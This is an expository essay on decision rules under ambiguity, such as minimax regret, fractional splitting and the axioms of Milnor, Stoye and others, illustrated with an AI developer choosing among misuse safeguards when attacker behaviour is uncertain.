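| 4 | none | none | all | 50 |

When the developer had to choose only one option, adding an independent copy of A moved the choice to B. When the developer can divide cases among the options, the first copy has the opposite effect and leaves B with almost no cases. Either A or A2 could now turn out best, and the developer can guard against both possibilities only by assigning some cases to each. Most of the cases assigned to A2 come from B.

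B gets none of the cases when there are three classifiers and all of them when there are four. Suppose the developer moves 1 percent of the cases from B to the classifiers. In the worst state, all but one of the classifiers do 20 points worse than B, so the move would lose 0.20 points if no cases went to the best classifier. But with k classifiers, one in k of the moved cases does go to the best one, where it does 70 points better than with the others. This adds back 0.70/k points. With three classifiers the gain is 0.23, more than the loss, so the developer should keep moving cases until B has none. With four it is 0.175, less than the loss, so the developer should leave them all with B. The gain and loss would be equal at 3.5 classifiers. Dividing cases among many independent options protects poorly against missing the best one, because each option gets only a small share.

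The step from three classifiers to four violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The fourth classifier gets no cases, yet adding it moves every case from the other three to B. However, maximum regret changes much less than the shares do. With three classifiers, using only B has a maximum regret of 50, compared with 46.7 for dividing the cases equally among the classifiers. With four, equal division has a maximum regret of 52.5, compared with 50 for using only B. A developer with three or four classifiers therefore adds little to its maximum regret by choosing either way. Further copies change nothing, since the maximum regret of using only B stays at 50 however many there are.

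The same result can occur with three options instead of five. If B's range were 56 to 60, a developer with only A and B would give A about 46 percent of the cases. With one independent copy of A added, the developer would give every case to B. None of the three options is dominated, because each classifier could still avert 90 points.

### Copies that share the original's fate

Tied copies have no such effect. If every copy averts exactly as much as A in every state, regret depends only on the classifiers' combined share of cases, q. The two regrets are 40q and 50(1 − q), as they were for A alone, so the classifiers together still get 5/9 of the cases and the maximum regret stays at 22.2, regardless of the number of copies.

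In between, the split changes gradually. Suppose A and A2 can differ by at most d points in any state. The regret if one of them turns out best is 50 − 50q + qd/2, and setting this equal to 40q gives

q = 50 / (90 − d/2).

The classifiers' share is 5/9 when d is 0 and 10/11 when d is 70. In the earlier example, testing two versions of a filter on the same recorded answers limited the difference to about 10 points. With d at 10, the classifiers would get 58.8 percent of the cases instead of 55.6, and the maximum regret would rise from 22.2 to 23.5. With splitting, any d above 0 shifts some cases, though a small d shifts only a few, whereas when the developer could pick only one option, a near-copy had no effect until d passed a threshold.

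### When a mitigation can be divided

The formula assumes that the effect of a split is the average of the two options' effects, weighted by the share of the population given each. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) note in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that most of the literature makes this assumption, and that it requires one person's treatment not to affect others. That requirement is reasonable for many medical treatments but less so for vaccines, which also protect the people around those who get them.

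Some safeguards fit the assumption. A developer could randomly assign user accounts to the classifier or the access check, or use one in some companies' deployments and the other in the rest. The average is then a fair description if most of the harm comes from people who use the account they have and don't look for one with a weaker safeguard.

If determined attackers can open new accounts until they find the weaker mitigation, any split between A and B averts only as much harm as the weaker one would alone. A split could then fall 50 points short of the better option, as when A would avert 90 and B only 40. Using B alone could also fall 50 points short, but using A alone could fall only 40 short, so a developer who expects this behavior should not split. A developer should also not split when one successful attack would do nearly all the damage, because protecting five ninths of the accounts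 would not prevent five ninths of the harm.

Some choices can't be divided among a population. A developer can't release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to some people and expect the others never to get them. Safeguards trained into the weights are also hard to apply to only some users unless the developer maintains several versions of the model.

If running two systems also adds a fixed loss of F points, the maximum regret of the split becomes 22.2 + F. F must then be below 17.8 for the split to be better than using A alone.

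A developer who can't divide the cases could still pick between A and B at random, with a 5/9 chance of A. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same whether the planner randomises person by person or once for the whole population. The average shortfall over the possible draws is again at most 22.2 points. But the developer ends up with a single mitigation, which may fall 40 or 50 points short. A developer who cares about the result after the draw gets none of the protection of a true split.

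Splitting also means treating similar people differently. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (2025) considers the objection that a society may want equal treatment for its own sake. An earlier paper, *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, examines whether working democracies could adopt such policies. In the x-pox case, everyone faces the same risk before the agency assigns treatments, so the objection concerns what happens to people afterwards. When a developer divides users among safeguards, the people at risk are often not those users. If a model helps someone attack a third party, the victim had no part in the assignment, and it is harder to argue that both sides faced equal chances.

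The case for splitting is stronger when the decisions come in stages. In a variant of the x-pox example, some people fall ill early and others later. Manski observes that dividing the early cases between the two treatments is then also an experiment, from which the agency can learn how to treat the later cases. A developer that releases a model in stages could learn in the same way, provided it can observe the harms that each mitigation fails to prevent.

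The planner must control the assignment, however. If people choose for themselves, the result may lie outside the range between the two treatments. Manski shows this with the Perry Preschool Project, an American trial in which 67 percent of the children who attended a preschool programme later finished high school, compared with 49 percent of those who did not. If the programme were optional, and we assumed nothing about how parents choose or how children respond, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16 to 100 percent. The trial is consistent with only 16 percent of children graduating either way, while some of the others graduate only if they attend and the rest only if they don't. If the parents of these other children all chose wrongly, only the 16 percent would graduate, and if they all chose correctly, every child would. A developer that lets its customers choose their own safeguard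 has the same problem, and testing each safeguard separately will not solve it.

### Adding sampling error

So far the planner has known the exact ends of each range. Real tests estimate them from a limited number of cases, so the planner needs a rule that gives a decision for every possible test result. Researchers judge such a rule by its expected regret in each state, averaged over the test results possible in that state.

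Montiel Olea and colleagues study a planner's choice between a new policy and the status quo. The planner sees estimates with normally distributed errors, but the policy's true effect can differ from what the estimates measure by a limited amount. For example, a country may have trial results only from other countries. No matter how many people take part in those trials, the effect at home could still be positive or negative.

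No rule is dominated in this setting, so discarding dominated rules does not narrow the choice. Suppose the planner changes a rule so that it adopts the policy more often after some results. If the evidence leaves the sign of the effect open, the change helps in states where the policy is good and hurts in states where the policy is bad but the data look the same. Even an absurd rule, such as adopting a policy only after poor results, is therefore better than each of its rivals in some state or other. In the simplest problem without missing information, by contrast, any rule that doesn't adopt the policy above some cut-off is dominated.

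Montiel Olea and colleagues identify another problem with maximin. They prove that, under a mild condition, a planner using it may ignore the data and keep the status quo. The condition is that the status quo's worst case is just as bad when we consider only states in which the new policy is no better. Adopting the policy can't help in those states, so no rule can improve the worst case, and never adopting it achieves the best worst case possible. Impressive results make no difference, since they could arise by chance in a bad state. This is harsher than maximin as applied to A and B earlier, where the developer took the ranges as settled and looked at the worst case within them, so a better test could still change the choice. Here the planner fixes the response to every possible result in advance and guards against all the states at once.

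How minimax regret uses the data depends on the size of the sampling error relative to the range left by missing information. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives an exact minimax regret rule for a broad class of choices between two policies. If the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, the rule gives everyone the policy that a weighted combination of the estimates favours. If the range is wide, it splits the population between the policies or randomises the choice. In the simplest case, the true effect lies within k of the quantity that the test estimates, the estimate has a standard error of σ, and splitting begins when k exceeds about 1.25σ. Below that level, the rule needs no added randomisation, because regret is averaged over all the results the test could have produced, and chance variation in those results already varies the choice.

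Yata applied the rule to a programme that built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso between 2005 and 2008. Officials had scored 293 villages and chosen those with the highest scores. Comparing villages just above and below the cut-off gives the effect of a school near that score, but not further down the list. Yata assumed a limit on how quickly school enrolment could change with the score, and asked whether to build schools in the top 20 percent of the villages that had missed out. Under the rule, the extra schools would not be worth their cost for a plausible range of limits.

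### Many optimal rules

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules share the smallest possible maximum regret, so minimax regret does not give a unique answer. Under mild conditions, none of these rules simply adopts the policy above a cut-off.

Treating B as the status quo and A as the new policy shows how large the disagreement is. A could be anywhere from 40 points worse than B to 50 points better, so the centre of the range is 5 and its half-width k is 45. Suppose the test estimates the centre with a standard error of 5 points. Since 45 is far more than 1.25 × 5, the developer should split for at least some results. The table applies two of the optimal rules to various estimates. One is a smooth curve from earlier work by Stoye and Yata. In the other, found by Montiel Olea and colleagues, the share of people given A rises in a straight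 line from zero to 100%.

| Estimated advantage of A over B | Share of A, straight-line rule | Share of A, smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| 40 | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| 45 | 100% | 89.7% |
| 60 | 100% | 95.4% |

Both rules have a maximum regret of 22.5 points. At an estimate of 5, both assign A the same share, to within rounding, as when the ends of the range were certain, which was 5/9. They differ when the evidence for A is strong. At an estimate of 60, the range for A's advantage runs from 15 to 105 points, so only sampling error could make A worse than B, but the smooth rule still assigns about one case in twenty to B.

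Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule. Policy makers may be reluctant to give a policy to only part of a population, because it is inconvenient or seems unfair, so it makes sense to choose the optimal rule that splits the population over the narrowest band of results. Among rules that treat both policies symmetrically and change most quickly near the middle, that is the straight-line rule, whereas the smooth rule splits the population whatever the result. The straight-line rule is also easier to explain, because it splits only when the estimated range includes both positive and negative effects.

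All these rules have the same maximum regret, so a planner who cares only about maximum regret has no reason to share their preference for less splitting. But the straight-line rule has another advantage over the smooth one. In the example that Montiel Olea and colleagues plot, its worst-case regret is lower at nearly every possible true value of the estimated quantity. The two rules tie on maximum regret because it depends only on each rule's worst point, and those points are equally bad.

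### Penalising variable regret

Regret can vary widely between samples, and expected regret does not show this. With no missing information, the minimax regret rule gives everyone the treatment with the better estimated outcome, however small the difference. When the estimates are close, a slightly different sample would have led to everyone getting the other treatment. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) therefore averages the square of regret, which gives one large shortfall more weight than several small ones with the same total.

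Under this criterion the planner always splits, however narrow the range. The share that gets the new treatment is

e<sup>2at</sup> / (e<sup>2at</sup> + 1),

where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a depends on how wide the range is compared with that error. With no missing information a is 1.23. An estimate one standard error above zero then gives the new treatment to 92 percent of people, and an estimate two standard errors above zero gives it to more than 99 percent. As the range widens a falls, and the split moves towards half and half. If a fell to 0.5, for example, the estimate one standard error above zero would give the new treatment to 73 percent.

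*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022), by the same three economists, had introduced the criterion and shown that when regret counts nonlinearly, splitting can dominate many of the rules that treat everyone or nobody. This is a stronger argument for splitting than minimax regret alone, but it depends on the planner disliking variable regret. The nonlinear criterion also matters only when there is sampling error. If the developer knows the ranges for A and B exactly, the split that minimises the largest regret also minimises its square, and A still gets 5/9 of the cases.

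### What more data can buy

When no outcomes are missing, larger tests eventually identify the best option, even among many. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* shows that choosing the treatment with the best observed results is optimal in the limit of large samples. Adding an independent copy of A would then not distort the choice, because the tests would show how good each version is.

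Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, considers treatments that either succeed or fail, and a population in which some people never enter the sample, such as those who don't volunteer for trials. If 20 percent of the population is missing, no sample can bring the maximum regret below 10 percentage points, which is half the missing share. A finite sample can reach this floor exactly. By Stoye's formulas, the required sample is 25 people, and testing more would not reduce the maximum regret further. If at least half the population is missing, sample size does not affect the maximum regret.

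Sampling more than 25 people doesn't reduce maximum regret because, in the worst state, the people who can be sampled do equally well on both treatments, so the sample gives no information about which is better for the rest. Larger samples do help in other states, for example when one treatment is so much better among the people sampled that it must be better overall. A planner who valued tests only by their effect on maximum regret would stop at 25 people and lose that benefit.

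As the election poll showed, missing outcomes call for a different kind of data rather than more of the same. In another example from Dominitz and Manski, people refuse to state their income in a survey, but tax or benefit records might supply it. A large survey can also become less informative as fewer people respond. The household survey behind the official American employment figures had a response rate of 67.1 percent in July 2025, down from nearly 90 percent a decade earlier. Without assumptions about the people who don't respond, the range for any share it measures has widened from about 10 percentage points to 33.

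The A/B tests that technology companies use to compare versions of a product have the same weakness, because no one can see how a user who got version A would have behaved with version B. Random assignment solves this problem in an ideal experiment, but Dominitz and Manski note that in real experiments people drop out or don't comply. A developer that tests a new access check on half its users will lose track of those who leave because of it, and some of them may have moved to another model to do the same harm.

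In the medical trial with 20 percent of outcomes missing, better data would remove the need to split patients between the treatments. Suppose the team traced three quarters of the missing patients and the cure rates among those with known outcomes stayed at 60 and 50 percent. The ranges would narrow to 57 to 62 percent for the new treatment and 47.5 to 52.5 percent for the old one. Because these ranges would not overlap, everyone should get the new treatment.

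Combining several sources can also narrow a range. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put the survival rate between 40 and 70 percent, between 20 and 60 percent, and between 50 and 100 percent. If their patients have the same true survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, which means between 50 and 60 percent. Both ends of this narrower range come from the two widest ranges, so a developer shouldn't discard a test merely because its range is wide. Combining tests of a safeguard likewise requires that it works equally well in each setting.

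Dominitz and Manski use the problem of missing data to question whether AI built on current methods will outperform people at such decisions. They report that machine learning usually assumes values are missing at random, and they reject the common belief that recording more facts about each person makes this assumption safe. They are right that no reasoner can tell which of two answers is true from data consistent with both. Their forecast about AI is weaker, because an AI system could design a follow-up study of the missing patients or find records nobody had thought to use, and either would supply the different kind of data they ask for.

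## Milnor's and Stoye's axioms: which rules let an added option matter

Adding the independent copy A2 changed the choice when the testers knew only its range. An added option can also reverse a minimax regret ranking when the developer knows exactly what each option would do in each state, as a small example with new numbers shows.

Suppose attackers will either write their harmful requests plainly or disguise them, and the developer doesn't know which. A and B now stand for two mitigations with the effects below, in points of harm averted minus cost. C is a word blocklist, which works well on plain requests. When requests are disguised, it stops few of them and still annoys customers. D is an older release of A that scores one point lower in both states.

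| Option | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 12 | −5 |
| D | −1 | 9 |

If A and B are the only options, A's maximum regret is 6 and B's is 7. Minimax regret therefore picks A, but adding C changes the choice.

| Option | Regret if plain | Regret if disguised | Maximum regret with C | Maximum regret without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
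| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 15 | – |

C raises the best available result for plain requests from 6 to 12, which adds 6 points to the regret of both A and B in that state. Plain requests were already A's worst state, so A's maximum regret doubles. B's regret there rises only from 0 to 6, and its worst state is still disguised requests. The developer therefore switches from A to B, not to C. Any added option that averts between 7 and 13 points on plain requests and less than 3 on disguised ones causes the same switch.

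Dividing cases between the options doesn't prevent the change either. With A and B alone, the split that minimises maximum regret gives A 7/13 of the cases, or 54 percent. Once C is available, A's share falls to 1/13, or 8 percent, and B gets all the rest.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. According to notes from cemmap, a research centre in London, he argued against minimax regret because it sometimes violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage had suggested minimax regret in 1951, but the axioms in his 1954 book lead to a different rule, maximising expected utility. Someone who follows that rule assigns a probability to each state and picks the option with the highest average value. Adding C cannot change that person's ranking of A and B, because each option's average depends only on its own results.

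### Ten axioms and four rules

In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum, Milnor (1951) studied rules of this kind using axioms, which are general requirements that a rule may or may not meet. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* notes that Hurwicz's axioms for the weighted average of best and worst cases appeared before Milnor's paper, and that Hurwicz took them from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

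The table compares maximin, Hurwicz's rule with a weight strictly between 0 and 1, minimax regret, and the rule of equal probabilities. The last, also called Laplace's rule, treats every state as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average effect. In the axioms' names, "column" means a state and "row" means an option.

| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin | Hurwicz | Equal probabilities | Minimax regret |
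|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all options on a menu, without cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | The labels of options and states don't matter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination | An option that does better in every state ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as effects approach certain values doesn't reverse when they reach them | yes | yes | yes | yes |
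| Linearity | The unit and zero point of the scale don't matter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity | An even split between two tied options ranks at least as high as either | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes |
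| Row adjunction | Adding any option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Special row adjunction | The same, but only if the added option is not the single best in any state | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Row adjunction is independence of irrelevant alternatives applied to the whole ranking. Minimax regret satisfies the ordering axiom because it never produces a cycle within one menu. The cycles described earlier come from comparing choices across different menus.

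Small changes to the example show why each of the other three rules fails an axiom. For column linearity, suppose the developer learns that a separate filter will avert another 10 points whenever requests are plain, whichever mitigation is in place. With the filter, A averts 10 points in both cases, and B averts 16 when requests are plain and 3 when they are not. Maximin ranked B above A before, by 3 to 0, but now ranks A above B, by 10 to 3. Hurwicz's rule with a weight of one quarter on the best case also switches from B to A. The filter helps A and B equally, so it gives no reason to switch. The maximum regrets stay at 6 for A and 7 for B, so minimax regret still selects A.

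For column duplication, suppose someone splits the plain requests into those in English and those in other languages, although the effects are the same for both. Before the split, the equal-probability rule favoured A, which averaged 5 against B's 4.5. With three states, A averages 3.3 and B averages 5, so the rule switches to B although the developer has learned nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a similar example and calls this the most influential objection to the rule.

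Hurwicz's rule also fails convexity. In an example with three states, two options each avert 10 points in a different state and nothing elsewhere. With weight h on the best case, each scores 10h. An even split between them averts 5 points in each of two states and scores 5h, so the rule ranks hedging below choosing either option alone.

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which axiom to give up. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, treats row adjunction as particularly important, column linearity as less important, and column duplication as unimportant. It therefore favours assigning equal probabilities. The slides wrongly list column duplication among the axioms that every rule satisfies, but their argument for equal probabilities doesn't depend on that error.

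Gustafsson proves that no rule could satisfy all the attractive axioms at once, if we strengthen domination slightly. The stronger version requires an option to rank higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The proof needs only three options:

1. P averts 2 and 1 points in two states, and Q averts 1 and 2. By symmetry they tie.
2. Split the second state into two identical ones. P now averts 2, 1 and 1, and Q averts 1, 2 and 2. By column duplication they still tie.
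3. Add R, which averts 2, 2 and 1. By row adjunction P and Q still tie.
4. Compare Q and R alone. Each is the other with two states swapped, so they tie, and by row adjunction they also tie when P is present.
5. P therefore ties with R. But R is at least as good as P everywhere and better in the middle state, so it should rank higher.

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how we divide the states, which makes the objection to equal probabilities less damaging. The proof also affects minimax regret, which fails row adjunction and the stronger form of domination. With P, Q and R on the menu, all three have a maximum regret of 1, so the rule ranks P and R equally. The developer can easily fix the domination failure by discarding dominated options first, which doesn't change the regret of any other option.

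### How the axioms lead to minimax regret

Maximin and minimax regret share most of these axioms. Milnor showed that each is the only rule satisfying a certain set of them, as Puppe and Schlag (2006) explain in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Both sets include ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, convexity and column duplication. Adding full row adjunction to these six leaves only maximin, while adding special row adjunction and column linearity instead leaves only minimax regret.

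A and B illustrate the main idea of the second proof. Column linearity allows us to subtract 6 points from both options when requests are plain and 10 when they are disguised. A's effects become −6 and 0, and B's become 0 and −7. The best result in each state is now zero, so these effects are the options' regrets with a minus sign.

We now add B*, whose adjusted effects are −7 and 0. B and B* are mirror images, so by symmetry they tie when they are the only options. Adding A doesn't break the tie, because A is not the single best option in either state. A beats B* on plain requests and equals it on disguised ones, so domination and continuity make A at least as good as B*, and therefore at least as good as B. B* is not the single best option in either state, so we can remove it without changing how A and B rank. The axioms therefore give the same ranking as minimax regret. Proofs for more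 than two states also use column duplication and convexity.

If C is on the menu, we must subtract 12 and 10 points instead. A's adjusted effects are then −12 and 0, and B's are −6 and −7, so the same kind of argument favours B. Column linearity lets us put both states on the same scale, but the amounts we subtract depend on the menu.

Puppe and Schlag found a gap in these results. The proofs use symmetry to swap effects between states, which is possible only if the same effects can occur in both. Suppose all possible effects are between 0 and 1 in a catastrophe and between 10 and 25 in ordinary times. A rule based only on the effects in ordinary times could then satisfy the same axioms as maximin, and so could a rule based only on the effects in the catastrophe. They show that a similar gap affects minimax regret, even though it depends only on differences within each state. They fix this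 by assuming that the ranges of possible effects overlap.

### What Hayashi and Stoye keep of independence

Row adjunction covers every added option, while special row adjunction covers only those that are not the single best option in any state. Special row adjunction therefore covers D, because A beats it in both states. Adding a dominated option doesn't change the maximum regrets of the others, so those of A and B stay at 6 and 7.

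The protection extends beyond dominated options. For example, option E averts 5 points on plain requests and 8 on disguised ones. Neither A nor B dominates it, but it is not the best option in either state, because B does better on plain requests and A does better on disguised ones. E has a maximum regret of 2, so the developer picks it. The regrets of A and B do not change, and A still ranks above B. If E later became unavailable, the developer could go back to A without recalculating.

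The economist Takashi Hayashi made this weaker requirement part of a broader theory in 2008. Hayashi's chooser calculates each option's expected regret under every probability distribution in a set, then picks the option whose highest expected regret is smallest. Puppe and Schlag explain that this rule becomes ordinary minimax regret if the set contains every distribution, and expected utility if it contains only one. Hayashi's axioms include special row adjunction under the name "Irrelevance of Dominated Acts", although it also covers options that aren't dominated, such as E.

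Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) brings several versions of minimax regret into one framework. A choice correspondence lists the options someone would choose from each possible menu. Theorists need such a list because no single preference ranking can describe someone whose ranking changes with the menu, as *Choice Structures in Games* explains.

Anderson and Zachary describe two limited forms of independence among the eight axioms from which Stoye derives minimax regret. One is the condition on options that are never strictly better than all the others. The other applies to menus where each option's effect is the same in every state, so the choice involves no uncertainty. Adding another such option can't change the choice unless the chooser picks it. Suppose one mitigation always averts 5 points and another always averts 4. Adding one that always averts 7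 raises their regrets from 0 and 1 to 2 and 3 but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

### Reversals as a sign of ambiguity

Stoye also uses failures of independence to detect ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person can't express as a single set of probabilities. If adding an option that someone doesn't choose changes their choice among the others, Stoye takes this as a sign that they perceive ambiguity.

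To see why, suppose first that the developer is sure that plain and disguised requests are equally likely. With only A and B on the menu, their expected regrets are 3 and 3.5. Adding C raises both by 3, to 6 and 6.5, so A still has the lower expected regret. The order of A and B would also stay the same under any other single probability, because an added option raises every existing option's expected regret by the same amount as it raises the expected value of the best available result.

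Now suppose the developer knows only that the chance of plain requests is between 40 and 60 percent, and judges each mitigation by its highest expected regret over that range.

| Option | Highest expected regret without C | Highest expected regret with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| B | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| C | – | 9.0 |

With C on the menu, the choice switches from A to B because the probability that gives the highest expected regret now differs between options. A's expected regret is highest at a 60 percent chance of plain requests, and B's at a 40 percent chance.

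If the range were only 46 to 54 percent, C would no longer reverse the ranking of A and B. No added option can reverse it unless the range includes chances above 7/13, or about 53.8 percent. If the whole range lies below that point, A has the higher expected effect under every probability in it. A's expected regret is then always lower than B's, whatever else is on the menu, and so its highest expected regret is lower too. An added option can therefore reverse the ranking of two mitigations only if the evidence leaves open which of them is better. Being very unsure how much harm either would avert is not enough.

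### Why no other regret formula keeps independence

Anderson and Zachary prove that any formula that keeps regret's focus on shortfalls will let C affect how A and B compare, unless the formula amounts to using probabilities. Squaring the regrets and adding them up therefore doesn't avoid the problem, and neither does combining the worst regret with the average.

Anderson and Zachary consider rules that score each option based on its regrets in the various states and pick the option with the lowest score. The score must change continuously with the regrets and never fall when a regret rises. Changing the results of a third option must also never affect how the rule ranks the other two. They show that, with at least three options and a finite number of states, any such rule must minimise expected cost under some set of probabilities for the states.

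The proof starts from the effect of improving a third option. Each option's regrets form a pair, with the regret for plain requests first. Without C, A has (6, 0) and B has (0, 7). Adding C raises the first number of each by 6, giving (12, 0) and (6, 7). Since the third option could have any results, independence requires the ranking of two pairs to stay the same whenever we add the same amounts to both.

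Suppose that two different pairs of regrets tie. Adding the difference between them to both produces another tie, one step further in the same direction, and repeating this gives a row of equally spaced ties. The point halfway between the two pairs must also tie. If it scored higher than the first pair, another half step would raise the score again, and the second pair would score higher than the first. The same argument rules out a lower score, and it works for thirds, quarters and all other fractions. By continuity, all the remaining points on the straight line through the two pairs also tie.

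Adding the same amounts to every pair on this line produces another line of ties, parallel to the first. On a graph with one regret on each axis, the ties therefore form parallel straight lines. With more states they form parallel flat surfaces. A score with this pattern can depend only on a weighted sum of the regrets,

p₁ × (regret if plain) + p₂ × (regret if disguised).

The weights can't be negative, because a higher regret never improves the score. Once rescaled to add up to 1, they work exactly like probabilities. Minimising expected regret is then the same as minimising expected cost, because the best available result has the same expected value for every option.

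Minimax regret fails this test because the lines connecting tied options have corners. The regret pairs (7, 0) and (0, 7) tie, since both have a maximum of 7. Adding 6 to the first number in each gives (13, 0) and (6, 7), which no longer tie because their maximums are 13 and 7. Adding the squared regrets also fails, because it makes the lines curved. Averaging the regrets gives straight lines, but it ranks options the same way as the rule of equal probabilities, so duplicating a state can change the ranking.

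Without independence, minimax regret can pick an option that no set of probabilities would favour. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, three options have different costs in three states. X costs 4, 3 and 3, Y costs 0, 5 and 2, and Z costs 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret picks X because its maximum regret is 4, compared with 5 for each of the others. But an even split between Y and Z costs 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which is less than X in every state, so Y or Z must have a lower expected cost than X whatever the probabilities.

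Someone who can divide the cases would use that split and never choose X. In such problems a minimax regret choice generally matches some set of probabilities, which statisticians call a least favourable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* points out that this prior depends on the decision rule and the available options. The prior doesn't necessarily describe what anyone believes about the states.

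Anderson and Zachary also consider comparing each option with the median result on the menu instead of the best. This makes it harder to exploit the rule by proposing an option with one very good result, but it does not restore independence. In the example, the largest shortfall from the median is 3 for A and 3.5 for B. Adding C changes the medians to 6 and 3, which are B's results, so B has no shortfall in either state and becomes the choice. C would have the same effect on the ranking of A and B if it averted 1,200 points on plain requests instead of 12.

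### Measuring from the worst option instead of the best

Gulko and Leung propose a rule called maximin safety, which compares each option with the worst on the menu instead of the best. An option's safety in a state is its effect minus the effect of the worst option in that state, and the rule picks the option whose smallest safety across states is largest. They illustrate it with hunters fleeing a bear, who only need to outrun the slowest of the group. Hayashi had used the same rule in a proof and called it "maximin joy".

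With only A and B on the menu, the rule can't choose between them. A is the worst option on plain requests and B is the worst on disguised ones, so each has a smallest safety of zero. The same is true of any two options when neither dominates the other. D breaks the tie:

| Option | Safety if plain | Safety if disguised | Smallest safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 |

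D is now the worst option on plain requests, one point below A. Maximin safety therefore picks A, even though D is just a slightly worse version of A. Adding D has no effect on minimax regret.

The supporters of B could do the same by adding an older release of B that averts 4 and 1 points. B's smallest safety would then rise to 2 while A's stayed at 1, so B would win. A team can change a choice under maximin safety just by offering a worse version of its own product. Under minimax regret, it has to offer something better than every existing option in at least one state, which is much harder if testers check the claim.

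Gulko and Leung show that maximin safety satisfies the axioms Stoye used for minimax regret, with one exception. Where minimax regret ignores an added option that is never strictly the best, maximin safety ignores one that is never strictly the worst. They consider the two rules about equally reasonable. They also note that both rules, along with maximin, fit a single formula. Each picks the option with the highest value of

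min over s of [w(c, s) − t(s)],

where t(s) is a benchmark for each state. Maximin sets the benchmark at zero, minimax regret at the best result on the menu, and maximin safety at the worst. An added option affects the ranking of the others only if it changes the benchmark.

A developer could also keep independence by fixing the benchmark in advance, for example at 12 points for plain requests and 10 for disguised ones, and not changing it when options are added. B would then rank above A with or without C. But the ranking would depend on the benchmark chosen. With 6 and 10 instead, A would always rank above B. The rule would also fail column linearity, because adding the same bonus to every option would change their distance from the fixed benchmark.

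Gulko and Leung offer maximin safety partly to explain how people choose. In the pen experiment described earlier, adding an ugly pen raised the share of people who chose the good pen from 36 to 46 percent, and maximin safety can explain this shift. They also cite studies that found such decoy effects in choices of cameras, health plans and political candidates, and in honeybees and grey jays. In some of these studies, the subjects only remembered a recent decoy that was no longer available.

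The pen experiment is weak evidence on its own. With little more than 100 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, the shares alone can't confirm that people follow maximin safety. Of the people who saw the ugly pen, 52 percent still kept the cash, and the rule is consistent with either choice. It favours the good pen if the ugly one might also be worth more than $6, because the cash is then the worst option in some state. It can favour the cash if the ugly pen is always worth less than $6. A developer also has no reason to copy the people whom the decoy swayed, since seeing the ugly pen gave them no information about the value of the good one.

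### Giving the probabilities different weights

Minimax regret gives every state the same standing, however implausible it has become. A rule from Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, takes account of plausibility without requiring a single probability for each state. The chooser starts with a set of probability distributions and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one at the full weight of 1. An option's score is its highest weighted expected regret:

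score of c = max over P of [weight of P × expected regret of c under P].

The rule chooses the option with the lowest score. If all the weights are 1, it is Hayashi's version of minimax regret. If there is only one distribution, it maximises expected utility.

In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake or ten, depending on how high the stairs were. The robot can continue, go back for a new batch, or open the container and check before deciding.

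| Action | Payoff if 1 is broken | Payoff if 10 are broken | Largest regret | Largest regret with the riskier action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Riskier action | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

With equal weights, the robot should check. If it could also take a riskier action that doubles the gains and losses of continuing, it should continue. The riskier action reverses the ranking of checking and continuing, even though it has twice the maximum regret of continuing.

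After each observation, a distribution's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what happened, and the weights are scaled so that the highest is 1. Suppose someone tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has a 90 percent chance of being true if one cupcake is broken and about a 35 percent chance if ten are, so the weight on ten broken cupcakes drops to about 0.39. Without the riskier action, the score for continuing is now about 3,900 and the score for checking is still 4,999, so the robot should continue.

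The same method limits C's influence on the choice between A and B. Suppose a test result is twice as likely when attackers disguise their requests as when they write them plainly. This result lowers the weight on plain requests to 0.5. With C included, A scores 0.5 × 12 = 6, B scores 7 and C scores 15, so A still has the lowest score and is chosen. Adding C can change the choice from A to B only if the weight on plain requests is above 7/12, or about 0.58.

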